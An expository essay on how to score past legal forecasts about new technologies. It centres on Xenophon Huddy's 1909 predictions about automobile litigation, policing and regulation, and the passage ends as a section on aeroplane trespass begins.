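# How Well Institutions Foresaw the Legal Problems of New Technologies

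## What counts as a legal forecast and how to score one

A legal forecast is a dated statement of what disputes, harms or rules a technology will bring, made before the courts have dealt with them. Judges, legislators, official commissions and law professors have made such forecasts since at least the nineteenth century, about technologies ranging from the camera to the drone. Some forecasts became statutes, and others went unnoticed in law journals. A later reader can score either kind by comparing it with the cases that followed to see how much of it came true.

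In 1890, for example, two Boston lawyers, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, argued in the *Harvard Law Review* that quick cameras and newspaper gossip were exposing people's private lives, and that courts should let the victims sue. A roughly similar case reached New York's highest court in 1902. Abigail Roberson, a young woman, had found her portrait used without her consent on some 25,000 flour advertisements, and she sued the flour company and a box company. The court ruled against her, but the next year the state legislature passed a statute giving people in her position the right to sue.

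Warren and Brandeis identified the harm correctly and even mentioned the unauthorised circulation of portraits. But they wrote mainly about the press, whereas the defendants in Roberson's case sold flour and boxes. They also looked to judges for a remedy, which in New York came from the legislature. The forecast counts as a success or half a success depending on how strictly it is scored, so it helps to settle the scoring rules before looking at more cases.

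Forecast scores matter in practice to lawmakers because of the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described in 1980 in *The Social Control of Technology*. As Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, drawing on his own wording, while a technology is young enough to control, nobody knows enough about its social harms to justify controlling it, and by the time the harms are plain, control has become slow and costly. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, a 2018 blog post from Technology Liberation Front, connects the dilemma with what lawyers call the pacing problem, the gap between fast technical change and slow legal change.

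Late control is hard partly because people and companies by then have a stake in the technology and resist change, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*. The article rejects the extreme form of the dilemma, in which nobody could ever act in time. Industrial countries have cut many environmental and safety risks over recent decades, often because the new machines gave off pollutants that scientists already understood.

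Collingridge's remedies were meant more to correct mistakes than to predict them. He wanted societies to keep several technical options open and to prefer technologies that people could still change later. Genus and Stirling complain that writers who cite the dilemma seldom engage with this part of his work. An anticipatory law, by contrast, is a statute or rule that lawmakers adopt before the harm it addresses is common or has reached the courts, so it depends on a forecast good enough to act on.

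### Where the forecasts are, and the legal terms in them

Institutions make forecasts in several settings, and the setting affects how far a forecast can be relied on. A judge deciding one dispute may comment on a future one, but such a comment, called an obiter dictum, is not binding. Treatises and law review articles have more room to examine how each existing doctrine would apply to a new technology, which is a good way to foresee rules but a poor way to foresee numbers. Governments and legislatures also commission reports from expert bodies. At legislative hearings, many witnesses want a bill to pass or fail, so they have a reason to exaggerate or downplay the expected harm.

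A statute that prohibits something hardly anyone has yet done is an implicit forecast that people would otherwise do it. Its text also shows fairly exactly which harm, wrongdoer and remedy the legislators had in mind, which can make an early statute easier to score than a speech.

Most of the disputes are American, and a few ideas from American law recur in them. Negligence is liability for harm that someone causes by failing to take reasonable care. The injured person has to show what a careful person would have done and that the defendant did less. Under strict liability, the injured person does not have to show carelessness. For example, a contractor who blasts rock with dynamite and breaks the windows next door generally has to pay, however careful the crew was. A forecaster who correctly predicts an injury but expects negligence where the courts apply strict liability overestimates how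 hard it will be for victims to win.

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state or local law. The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so where Congress or a federal agency has regulated a subject, a court may refuse to enforce a town's ordinance on it or may dismiss a claim under state law. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and generally requires police to get a judge's warrant before they search a home. It restrains only the government, so someone whose neighbour spies on them has to rely on another rule, usually in state law. An intermediary is a company that carries or hosts what other people say or sell. Victims often want to sue it because the speaker or seller is out of reach.

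### Five questions

A reader can check a legal forecast by splitting it into five questions: what harm the forecaster expected, who would sue whom, under which rule, when the cases would begin, and how frequent they would be.

In an invented example, a state law commission reports in 1960 on a new product, the garden sprinkler with a timer, and makes a prediction under each heading. Twenty years later, a researcher compares each prediction with the earliest reported court decisions on that kind of dispute.

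| Question | The commission's forecast, 1960 | What happened by 1980 | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| What harm? | Sprinklers will flood the cellars next door | Cellars flooded | Right |
| Who sues whom? | Neighbours will sue the sprinkler's owner | Neighbours sued the maker of the timer, which stuck | Half right |
| Under which rule? | Negligence | Strict liability for a defective product | Wrong |
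| When? | First cases in 1970 | First reported decision in 1972 | Right |
| How often? | Dozens of suits a year | Six reported decisions in all | Probably wrong |

Two of these grades rely on scoring rules from earlier studies. The predicted date is two years off but still passes, because *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) accepts any event within 30% of the forecast's time span on either side of the predicted date. For a ten-year forecast that means three years each way, so anything from 1967 to 1973 counts. The half mark follows *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti 2018), which let assessors award a quarter, a half or three quarters of a point, because over decades a prediction may come true in an altered form.

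The commission's forecast was a hit, though a patchy one. A hit is a forecast dispute that arises in roughly the form the forecaster described. A miss is an important dispute that nobody forecast. It would have been a miss if, in the dry summer of 1975, the water company had also unexpectedly sued householders whose timers had all drained the mains at dawn. A false alarm is a forecast dispute that never arises, or arises on a far smaller scale. The flooding forecast would have been a false alarm if the cellars had stayed dry, or if two had flooded in twenty years. A self-defeating forecast fails because people act on it and prevent the harm. The flooding forecast would have been self-defeating if the legislature had read the report in 1961 and required a shut-off valve on every timer, and the valves had kept the cellars dry.

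The five grades are more useful reported separately than added up. A legislator deciding whether to act mostly needs to know the harm and how common it will be, while the drafter of a liability rule needs to know who will sue whom. Requiring a forecast to get all five right would also leave very few hits. A forecaster with an independent 80% chance of getting each answer right has about a 33% chance of getting all five right. In *What Next?*, Etheredge (1997) retells a related point that the MIT political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool liked to make. Given three possible outcomes with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, Pool would predict the third, but he would also predict that he was wrong, since the chance of one of the other two was 0.6.

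### What distorts the score

The most obvious obstacle to scoring a forecast is vague wording. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reviewed old long-range predictions for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and found many that nobody could score. A 1972 prediction that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 can be marked right or wrong, but the accuracy of a 1964 prediction that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988 depends on what counts as reliable. The legal equivalent is a warning that a new device will raise difficult questions of liability, which could hardly turn out wrong. Forecasters also seldom say how confident they are, though someone who thinks a lawsuit is possible should be scored differently from someone who thinks it nearly certain.

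A lenient scorer can count vague predictions as successes. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* reports a count in which about 80% of the predictions in H. G. Wells's 1901 book *Anticipations* came out "at least partly" right. That may be fair to Wells, but the figure depends a good deal on credit for partly correct predictions, so it is not comparable with one from a scorer who required the whole prediction to be right.

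Hindsight also affects which forecasts people remember. American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* recounts how William Orton, president of the telegraph company Western Union, declined to buy Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patents for $100,000 in late 1876. People repeat the story because the patents became so valuable, while refusals to buy worthless patents are forgotten. Some remembered forecasts were never made. Wondermark's *True Stuff* showed that a much-quoted Western Union memo dismissing the telephone was a fabrication, after finding no trace of it in newspapers from 1876 to 1900 or in any document up to 1950. In law, people are likewise more likely to remember an article that a court later cited. Starting from the documents of the period and scoring every prediction in them, including those that now look silly, protects against these errors.

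Published court decisions are also an incomplete record, because parties settle most civil suits before judgment and American trial courts decide many of the rest without publishing an opinion. Reported decisions come largely from appeals, and people pay for an appeal mainly when the law is unsettled or the stakes are high. Six reported sprinkler cases could reflect six floods or six hundred. If the owners' insurers had paid every neighbour with a wet cellar, the forecast of frequent harm could have been correct even with almost no reported cases. So the "how often" grade is usually the least reliable of the five, unless someone has counted court filings, insurance claims or complaints to an agency.

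Forecasts are hardest to score when they lead to laws that prevent the predicted cases, because the court records then look the same as they would after a false alarm. The National Academies' *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies* suggests judging a forecast by whether the decisions people base on it turn out better than the ones they would have made without it. By that measure, the sprinkler commission did very well in the version with the valve, although it is harder to show that the valve was the reason for the better outcome.

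Civilian nuclear power illustrates the difficulty. Many people in the 1970s expected catastrophe, but *Social Control of Technological Risks* puts the number of projected radiation deaths from the 1979 Three Mile Island accident at zero. The article credits layers of backup equipment, training, and a small number of competently run plants. A sceptic could answer that the danger was never as great as people feared. It helps to compare Chernobyl, where the Soviet Union took less care, using a dangerous reactor design and untrained operators. About 35 people died soon after the 1986 accident there, and the article gives a projection of about 4,000 later cancer deaths. If there is neither a comparison like this nor a record of harm from before the law, the fair grade is "unknown".

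### What the record of technology forecasts suggests

Pool also left the best model for checking old predictions. In 1976 he gathered forecasts of the telephone's social effects made between its invention in 1876 and the Second World War, recorded who had made them, and asked which had been good, which had been wrong, and why. In an 1878 letter from London to the organisers of a new telephone company, Bell described wires joining houses, shops and factories through a central office, which is close to what engineers later built. The predictions that the telephone would defeat crime came from journalists and reformers, not from the police or the people developing the system. Pool found very few significant forecasts by historians or social scientists.

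*Forecasting the Internet* (Book and Frontani, 2002) built on Pool's work to assess early predictions about the internet. Elon University, where Book and Frontani worked, keeps a database of more than 4,000 such predictions from 1990 to 1995, drawn from nearly 500 publications. Collections of legal forecasts on that scale are hard to find, so the nearest base rates come from forecasts of technology itself.

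The best-known test scored 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, of the Hudson Institute think tank, listed in 1967 as very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts to rate each item. The scale, described in Muehlhauser (2016), *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, had five points, from "Bingo" to "What?". An item counted as accurate if its average rating was "Okay", the second point, or better. About 45% of the items passed. Satellite broadcasts to home receivers scored well and human hibernation scored badly. The judges disagreed most over loosely worded items, such as new techniques for keeping fit.

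Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser thinks they meant it, because they gave a second list of "less likely" innovations even odds, give or take a factor of five. The top of that range is about 83%, so they must have thought the items on the main list were even more likely. If so, they were badly overconfident. Muehlhauser also points out that nobody polled other experts in 1967, so it is hard to say whether 45% was a poor result or a respectable one on difficult questions.

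Success rates varied widely by field. About 80% of the items in computers and communication succeeded, while every other field was below about 50%. Albright attributes the success in computing to trends that forecasters could extend, since computing power was already rising and its cost already falling in 1967. Court disputes seldom follow such trends, so the 45% figure is probably a safer estimate for legal forecasts, though it may still be too high.

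Forecasts seem to be less accurate at longer horizons, though the studies do not fully agree. Kott and Perconti cite work by Fye and colleagues (2013) in which 38 to 39% of technology forecasts succeeded at horizons of up to ten years and only 14% beyond that. Mullins, who looked only at forecasts of ten years or more, found no further decline with distance, but she could check just 435 of 761 usable forecasts, and the unchecked ones may have differed. Kott and Perconti judged the accuracy of 81 military forecasts for 2020 to be quite high. Their test was lenient in some respects, because they counted a technology as having arrived if any developed country had a qualified prototype or an experimental version in use.

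Unlike those studies, Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, separated predictions about technology from predictions about its effects. He compared American predictions from those fifty years with the outcomes and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions about effects were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. General technical knowledge was at best weakly related to accuracy, and specialist knowledge was unrelated to it. A legal forecast is a forecast of effects, since it requires foreseeing how people will use a technology, whom it will hurt, which of the injured will go to court, and how a judge will rule.

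## Automobiles: accidents, manufacturers and the police

American courts had been deciding car cases for only about ten years when Xenophon Huddy, a New York lawyer, published the second edition of *The Law of Automobiles* (Huddy, 1909). The book mostly reported what judges and legislatures had already done. But a lawyer who calls a rule settled is predicting that courts will keep following it, and Huddy also said outright what he expected on some subjects that had not yet produced any cases. His predictions are detailed enough to check against what happened after 1909.

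He usually took the motorist's side, so he was not a neutral forecaster. In his prefaces he thanked *The Horseless Age*, a motoring magazine, for its help, and credited men "prominently interested in automobiling" with encouraging him to write. His broadest prediction was that the car would cause "a vast amount of litigation" and that car law would outgrow the law of railroads. He was right, though few lawyers in 1909 would have disagreed. His more specific claims had mixed results.

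### Frightened horses and vicious dogs

The first rules for powered vehicles on ordinary roads dated from the age of steam. In Britain, the Locomotive Act of 1865 required someone carrying a red flag to walk at least 60 yards ahead of a road engine, and limited the engine to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns. Parliament relaxed the flag requirement in 1878 but still required someone to walk in front until 1896, when it exempted light vehicles. A similar New York statute required a person "of mature age" to go an eighth of a mile ahead of a steam vehicle, with a red light at night. Huddy reported that a New York court had refused to apply the statute to cars, reasoning that it concerned heavy traction engines and that sending a person ahead would do no good.

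The legislators who wrote these laws foresaw that machines would endanger other people on the road, but they were thinking of a machine other than the car. Early rules for cars were sometimes just as drastic. In 1905 the California Supreme Court upheld a county ordinance that banned cars from country roads at night, because horses there were not used to them.

Frightened horses worried people so much that Huddy gave them their own chapter. Many states required a driver to stop when someone with a nervous horse raised a hand, and the Illinois Supreme Court held that a driver whose car was plainly causing danger had to stop even without a signal. Nine days after the date on Huddy's preface, the Supreme Court of Kansas decided a typical case, *McDonald v. Yoder* (1909). Yoder and two other girls were riding through Earleton when a car came round a corner 250 or 300 feet ahead and drove towards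 them down the middle of the road at ten to thirteen miles an hour. Yoder's horse bolted towards a tree with a low branch, and she hurt herself jumping off. McDonald, the driver, testified that he never saw the girls or their horses. The court upheld the jury's verdict for Yoder on ordinary negligence principles, since a driver taking reasonable care would have noticed the horse's fright and slowed down or moved over.

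A 1903 Kansas statute spelled out much the same duty. Another clause, apparently included as a joke, protected the right of any "political chauffeur" to drive an "automobilious band-wagon" at whatever speed was safe for those on board.

Huddy expected disputes over frightened horses to disappear. He wrote that horses were getting used to cars, and that the special rules would serve no purpose once horses stopped shying. The disputes did disappear, but mainly because horses left the roads. In 1936 Richard Nixon, the future president, surveyed car accident law as a student at Duke in *Changing Rules of Liability in Automobile Accident Litigation*, and he needed only a footnote for the subject. He recalled in it that judges had begun with a general duty of care and then laid down exact rules about when to stop, and that legislatures had added statutes. Lawyers had worked out a fairly complete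 code for a problem that was about to vanish. The legal scholar Kyle Graham later used this episode to argue that a technology's early cases can be unrepresentative.

Some lawyers for injured people argued that car owners should be strictly liable for the harm their cars did, not just liable for negligence, because the keeper of an animal known to be vicious is strictly liable. In *Lewis v. Amorous* (1907), the Georgia Court of Appeals refused to class cars with "bad dogs, vicious bulls, evil disposed mules and the like". Judge Powell wrote that people had reason to fear the ferocity of drivers, but that the cars themselves were usually harmless. He added that Georgia paid its judges too little for many of them to own a car, but that those who had ridden in one knew it sometimes would not move at all. Huddy objected only to this suggestion that cars were unreliable.

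He considered this the more important of two principles that courts had established since his first edition in 1906, and he reported that every state high court to face the question had agreed. Florida's Supreme Court departed from it in 1920 by calling a car in operation a dangerous instrumentality, but the principle held up as a prediction for most of the country, where someone hit by a car still had to prove negligence. The consequences of requiring that proof became clear only when there were many more cars.

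### When the steering fails

Huddy had found no reported decision on whether a manufacturer could be liable for a car accident, but he thought such decisions were "bound to arrive". He described the kind of accident that would lead to one, in which a car travelling at a fair speed suddenly shoots off the highway and over a drop because the steering gear has broken or one of its joints has cracked. In his view, only the manufacturer was to blame, and it could not shift the blame to the firm that had supplied the steel.

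A rule called privity of contract generally allowed a person hurt by a carelessly made product to sue only the party that had sold it to him. The usual authority for the rule was *Winterbottom v. Wright*, an English case of 1842. A mail-coach driver, lamed when his coach collapsed, lost his suit against the man who had contracted with the Postmaster General to keep the coach in repair. One judge feared that if the driver could sue, so could every passenger and bystander. Car makers commonly sold through dealers, so the rule could leave an ordinary motorist unable to sue the manufacturer.

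Huddy cited *Winterbottom* in a footnote and repeated an English textbook writer's view that a carriage builder owed no duty to later users unless the carriage was dangerous in itself or the builder knew of a hidden danger. But in the same chapter he wrote that manufacturers owed the public, as well as their customers, a duty to attach tyres safely. He also thought they impliedly promised purchasers a car that was reasonably safe to drive. He did not reconcile these statements, and said only that the remaining questions were of "some little difficulty".

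Donald MacPherson bought a Buick from a dealer. While he was driving it, the wooden spokes of one wheel crumbled, and the car collapsed and threw him out. Buick had bought the wheel from another company and had not inspected it, though there was evidence that a reasonable inspection would have revealed the defect. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), New York's highest court held, in an opinion by Judge Benjamin Cardozo, that Buick was liable for negligence even though it had sold the car to the dealer, not to MacPherson.

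Cardozo began with an exception to the privity rule. Since 1852, when a woman recovered from a dealer who had put a harmless medicine's label on a jar of poison, New York courts had let people who weren't party to a sale sue over dangerous things. Later judges had applied the exception to a badly built scaffold and an exploding coffee urn, neither of which is dangerous in the way poison is. Cardozo concluded that the exception should cover anything reasonably certain to endanger life if made carelessly. A car designed to go fifty miles an hour met that test. If the maker also knew that people other than the buyer would use the thing without testing it again, the maker had a duty to take care. Buick obviously knew this, since it sold the car to a dealer, who would almost certainly not use it himself.

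This did not contradict *Lewis v. Amorous*. The Georgia judges had denied that a sound car was dangerous by nature, and Cardozo needed to find only that a carelessly made car was dangerous. Chief Judge Willard Bartlett dissented, arguing that at MacPherson's speed of eight miles an hour, a bad wheel was no more dangerous on a car than on a carriage.

On the five questions, Huddy correctly predicted the harm, who would sue whom, and that the manufacturer would try to blame a supplier. He deserves perhaps half a mark for the rule, because he asserted that manufacturers were liable without saying how a court would reach that result when the buyer's contract was with the dealer. He gave no date, but the leading case came within seven years. Some courts took longer to change. A federal appeals court that had sided with Cadillac in 1915 over another broken wheel reversed itself only in 1919, and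 Massachusetts kept the old rule until 1946.

An accident similar to the one he had imagined also took place, in New Jersey in 1955. Helen Henningsen was driving a Plymouth her husband had bought ten days earlier when she felt something crack. The steering wheel spun in her hands and the car swerved off the highway into a wall. In *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960), the state's Supreme Court let her recover from the manufacturer and the dealer without proving negligence. The judges relied on an implied promise that the car was fit to drive, much like the one Huddy had described, and extended it to a driver who had not bought the car.

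He expected safety legislation much too early. He complained that manufacturers cared only about speed and power, and warned that unless they built safer cars there would "inevitably come unwelcome legislation", possibly including limits on gearing to keep cars slow. Congress did not pass a general vehicle safety law until 1966, when about 50,000 Americans a year were dying on the roads. Ralph Nader, a lawyer, helped bring it about. In 1965, in an article in *The Nation* and then in his book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, he argued that the rear suspension of General Motors' Chevrolet Corvair could make drivers lose control in a turn, and that the company had delayed an inexpensive fix. General Motors hired detectives to investigate him and had to apologise at a Senate hearing, which helped the bill. Federal tests published in 1972 found that the Corvair handled no worse than comparable cars, so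 Nader's best-known example was weaker than his general case.

Huddy's warning took 57 years to come true, so a legislator in 1909 could have done little with it. It also only partly matched the regulation that followed. Huddy feared cheap labour and bad steel. Congress did not limit gearing, and many of the first federal standards concerned what happened to people inside a car during a crash, requiring such things as seat belts and steering columns that gave way on impact.

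He did better with exhaust fumes, though he gave them barely a page. He mentioned a French claim that they were stunting plants along the boulevards and admitted that nobody had established their effect on health, but he thought legislators could act anyway because the smell was unpleasant. California and then Congress began regulating exhaust in the 1960s. The fumes turned out to be far more harmful than he had expected, and handling the engine carefully, which he thought would solve the problem, was not enough.

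### Lending the car

Huddy also called it settled that an owner who lent his car was not liable for what the borrower did with it. Nor was an employer liable for a chauffeur who was driving for his own amusement, even with permission, though Huddy thought that ruling had gone "almost to the limit".

He was referring to cases like *Cunningham v. Castle*, which a New York appeals court decided in 1908. At about eleven one night, Castle lent his Mercedes to his chauffeur, Harry Boes, for an hour or two. Boes drove a friend and two women uptown and, at about half past one in the morning, hit the plaintiff beside Central Park. The court held that Castle was not liable because Boes had been using the car for his own purposes. Judge Houghton dissented, writing that if a railroad official lent an engineer a locomotive for a private trip, nobody would say that the engineer alone was liable for the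 people he injured.

Michigan's legislature abandoned the rule in 1909, the same year that Huddy restated it. *The Family Automobile* (McCall, 1930) describes the statute, which made owners liable for the negligence of anyone driving their cars, except after a theft. The state's Supreme Court struck it down in 1913, in a case about two garage mechanics who had injured someone while testing a customer's car. The court objected that the statute could make an owner pay for a driver who had no permission and whom he had done nothing to encourage. In 1915 the legislature passed a narrower version, limited to drivers who had the owner's consent or knowledge, and the courts upheld it.

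In other states judges reached a similar result on their own. By then fathers were buying cars for the whole family, and when a son or daughter with no money ran someone over, a judgment against the child was worth nothing. Ordinary law made an owner liable for a driver who was working for him, so some courts stretched the idea of work. They reasoned that a father who bought a car for his family's pleasure had made their pleasure his business, so a son out driving for fun was carrying on his father's business. Lawyers called this the family purpose doctrine. As Nixon recounts, New York's highest court rejected it in 1917, remarking that nobody had ever said such a thing about a man who let his family use a boat or golf clubs. Tennessee's Supreme Court adopted it the next year in *King v. Smythe*, where the son was 25, and said fairly openly that justice between the parties mattered more to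 it than agency theory.

Carriage-era precedents did not settle whether a car owner was liable for someone else's driving. In 1864 Kentucky's highest court held a father liable when his son, driving two sisters to a picnic, ran into another carriage. It relied on that case in 1912 to hold a car owner liable. Maine's court excused a father in 1880 after his son left a horse untied in the street, and relied on that case in 1920 to excuse a car owner. A treatise writer applying existing doctrine to the car could have found support for either answer.

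McCall thought that a court deciding such a case in 1908 "could not possibly foresee" why owners might need to be liable for their families' driving. That seems a little generous, since Houghton saw part of the difficulty that year and Michigan's legislators acted on it the next. Huddy had a handful of decisions, many of them about chauffeurs and wealthy men's cars, and he took their agreement to mean that the question was settled. By 1936, Nixon counted six states whose statutes made owners liable for anyone driving with their consent, in addition to those where judges had adopted the family purpose doctrine.

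### Too many accidents

The United States had roughly 300,000 registered motor vehicles in 1909 and about 20 million in 1925. *Compulsory Insurance Against Motor Vehicle Accidents* (Elsbree and Roberts, 1928) reports that cars were killing more than 25,000 Americans a year by the late 1920s.

In 1905 Huddy discussed every reported case on drivers' liability in four pages. He predicted that all the cars "constantly whizzing" through towns and villages would produce rulings peculiar to the automobile. Nixon opened his 1936 article by checking that forecast. He found that judges still insisted, almost without exception, that they were applying the same rules as in the days of the horse and buggy, but that so much law now applied only to cars that a full account would have needed an encyclopedia. Most of that law pointed towards what he called a "steady erosion of fault".

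Under the traditional rule of contributory negligence, a victim who had been even slightly careless recovered nothing, so courts had to reconstruct what both the driver and the victim had done. Nixon thought this had been manageable with slow cars on poor roads, but a collision between fast cars on concrete might result from a split-second mistake, and the trial might come long afterwards. Elsbree and Roberts made the same complaint about witnesses, and added that in fatal cases the only evidence of negligence might be lost with the victim's death. When the facts were doubtful, juries could pick the side they preferred. In the courts of four cities, they found for the plaintiff about two-thirds of the time.

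Judges tried to regain some control by writing fixed rules. In some states, a driver who failed to stop, look and listen at a railway crossing automatically lost his case. In 1927, in *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. Goodman*, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes suggested that a driver who could not otherwise tell whether a train was coming should get out of his vehicle to look. Seven years later, in *Pokora v. Wabash Railway*, the Supreme Court declined to follow him. Cardozo, by then a justice, urged caution in setting standards of behaviour that had not grown out of experience.

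Even a plaintiff who won often went unpaid. With money from the Rockefeller Foundation, a committee of lawyers and judges spent over two years finding out what became of accident victims, and reported to Columbia University's council for social science research in 1932. Shippen Lewis, who had directed the study, defended its conclusions four years later. Lewis, in *The Merits of the Automobile Accident Compensation Plan*, gave these figures for the share of victims who received any money at all:

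| Result of the accident | Driver insured | Driver uninsured |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary disability | 86% | 27% |
| Permanent disability | 96% | 21% |
| Death | 88% | 17% |

Full payment was rarer. Among people left permanently disabled, 63% of those hit by insured drivers received enough to cover their medical bills and lost wages to date, compared with 5% of those hit by uninsured drivers. The cases came from only ten localities, and Lewis conceded that some details were inaccurate, but victims of insured drivers fared better in every locality. Drivers with property to lose had the most reason to insure, so part of the gap probably arose because uninsured drivers were poorer. Insurers estimated that only about 27% of American vehicles had liability cover in 1929.

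Massachusetts had already passed the country's first compulsory insurance law for cars in 1925. A legislative committee had reported that cars were killing or injuring more than 20,000 people a year in the state and that only about 30% of cars there were insured. Under the law, before registering a car, an owner had to show a policy or bond that would pay up to $5,000 for one victim and $10,000 for one accident, or else deposit $5,000 with the state.

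The law did not change the fault rule, but fault seemed to matter less afterwards. The Columbia investigators studied 1,749 cases in Boston and Worcester, and insurers paid nothing in only 139 of them, or 8%. Lewis saw this as "a strong leaning" towards liability without fault. Insurers may also have found small claims cheaper to pay than to fight. Serious cases moved slowly. Across the study as a whole, half of the claims for death or permanent disability were still open after six months.

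The Columbia committee wanted every owner to carry insurance that paid victims limited sums regardless of fault, as workmen's compensation already did for workplace injuries. Elsbree and Roberts had proposed something similar. They thought it constitutional, partly because the Supreme Court had called motor vehicles "dangerous machines" in *Hess v. Pawloski* (1927), which upheld a law that made it easier to sue out-of-state drivers. *Lewis v. Amorous* had kept courts from imposing strict liability, and reformers were now asking legislatures for a version of it.

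The *Foreword* (1936) to the issue of *Law and Contemporary Problems* that carried Nixon's and Lewis's articles described the compensation plan as untried but widely debated. Massachusetts adopted a no-fault scheme in 1970, and only a minority of states have done so since. Between 1927 and 1936, seventeen states had moved the other way by making it harder for a passenger riding free to sue the driver. Nixon attributed this mainly to a suspicion that friends and relatives were colluding to collect from the driver's insurer.

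Huddy foresaw the lawsuits but not how their number would change the law. None of his 26 chapters is about liability insurance. He came close to the subject once, when he warned that motor passenger companies were often too poorly financed to pay a large judgment, but he did not say the same of private drivers.

As early as 1949, James Willard Hurst of the University of Wisconsin was studying how far anyone planned the law's response to the car, in a manuscript published much later as Hurst (2022), *Chapter Eight—Technology and the Law*. Judging by the dates, lawmakers mostly reacted to events. Massachusetts required insurance after uninsured drivers had become a familiar problem, and Congress set safety standards after decades of heavy casualties. The clearest exception is the Michigan statute of 1909, which failed in its first form.

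### Congress and the Sunday drive

Motorists in 1909 often worried more about government than about lawsuits. Each state had its own registration rules and fees, and some people wanted Congress to replace them with a single federal system. The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce among the states, but it was unclear whether commerce included private trips across state lines, such as a family outing from New York to Philadelphia.

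Henry Billings Brown, a retired Supreme Court justice, wrote in the *Yale Law Journal* in February 1908 that it was "very doubtful" whether Congress's power over interstate commerce covered private vehicles that crossed state lines only occasionally for pleasure. Huddy agreed that Congress could not regulate such trips directly, but he thought Brown's view too broad. He suggested that Congress could first take control of the interstate highways, as it had done with navigable rivers, and then regulate everyone who used them.

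Their doubts about direct regulation soon proved wrong. In *Caminetti v. United States* (1917), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of men who had taken women from California to Nevada for affairs, with no commercial motive, so Congress could evidently regulate some private journeys. Two years later, Congress made it a federal crime to take a stolen car across a state line. Huddy was also wrong that a state could charge motorists only what it cost to run the registration system. In *Kane v. New Jersey* (1916), the Court let New Jersey charge visitors a fee that helped pay for its roads.

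Both men were more accurate about who would govern drivers. Congress never took over registration, driving licences or ordinary traffic rules, which the states still run. Huddy's prediction that precise uniformity among state laws would be "utterly impossible" has also held up. The federal government became important mainly by regulating car design and funding roads, which neither man discussed.

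### The traffic stop

Huddy wrote a good deal about the police, nearly all of it about speeding. An officer would choose a stretch of road, often a city block he assumed was 264 feet long, and time cars along it with a stop-watch. Huddy tried this himself with several helpers and found that a person watching a car come towards him always recorded too short a time, which made the car seem faster than it was. He advised accused drivers to measure the course and to check whether their car could climb the hill at the alleged speed. He also complained about constables who stretched ropes across the road or drew pistols on people suspected of a misdemeanour.

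Those disputes did reach the courts, but he wrote no chapter on whether an officer who had stopped a car could search it, a question the Supreme Court took up within sixteen years. In December 1921, federal Prohibition agents on the road between Grand Rapids and Detroit recognised George Carroll and John Kiro, who had earlier offered to sell them whiskey. The agents stopped the car without a warrant, tore open the seat upholstery and found 68 bottles of spirits. In *Carroll v. United States* (1925), the Court upheld the search. Chief Justice William Howard Taft reasoned that police could usually get a warrant before searching a house, but a car might be gone before they found a judge. Officers still needed probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the car was carrying something illegal, and Taft wrote that agents could not stop every car on the chance of finding liquor.

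*Carroll* was about bootleggers, but cars changed policing for nearly everyone. In *The New Public* (2016), the legal historian Sarah Seo argues that before the car, American communities had largely policed themselves through custom and private lawsuits, and that patrolling officers had mostly bothered people on the margins, such as drunks, vagrants and prostitutes. Cars put ordinary people in regular contact with the police. Fast traffic was dangerous, so states wrote long lists of rules to control it, and officers had to decide which of the many people breaking them to stop. Judges reasoned that because the state regulated cars so heavily, a car did not deserve as much privacy as a house.

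One of Seo's main sources is Charles Reich, a Yale law professor who wrote in 1966 about the many times police had stopped him while driving, in states from New York to Oregon and always in daylight. When he asked why, officers told him they were "just checking". One said he could stop anyone, anywhere, at any time, for no reason. The Supreme Court has since ruled on glove compartments, car boots, paint samples and how long an officer may keep a driver waiting for a sniffer dog. Seo also cites the legal scholar David Sklansky, who has criticised the Court for not recognising that car stops raise special concerns for Americans who are not white.

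This was the largest miss in Huddy's forecast, although only a search of the period's journals could show whether another writer did better. Several causes of the disputes did not yet exist in 1909. National Prohibition began in 1920. The Supreme Court did not bar federal courts from using illegally seized evidence until 1914, and before then most defendants had little to gain by challenging a search. In 1909, cars also still belonged mostly to the well-off. Yet Huddy had noticed that the police were now stopping a new class of person. He wrote that most motorists were "respectable, law abiding citizens" and concluded that officers ought to treat them more politely.

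## Aeroplanes over private land

Lawyers who wrote about aeroplanes had almost no decisions to work from, while Huddy, writing about cars in the same period, had about ten years of them. They did have a Latin maxim, *cuius est solum, eius est usque ad coelum*, which means that whoever owns the soil owns everything above it up to the heavens. Taken literally, it meant that every pilot who flew over a farm without the owner's permission was trespassing.

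A landowner can sue for trespass when someone enters the land without permission, even if the visitor does no damage. To win a suit for nuisance, the owner has to show that someone is seriously interfering with their use of the land, for example with smoke or noise. If flying over land counted as trespass, an owner could sue over a plane they had barely noticed.

### Ownership up to the heavens

Courts were still citing the maxim when the Wright brothers first flew in December 1903. *Airspace Ownership Controversies in the United States* (Simoneau, 2023) describes two of the cases. In 1902 Iowa's Supreme Court held that reaching an arm over a neighbour's land was a trespass, and in 1906 New York's highest court ruled against a telephone company that had strung a wire above someone's property. The New York judges reasoned that the wire differed only in degree from a beam, a bridge or a bridge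 with a house on it.

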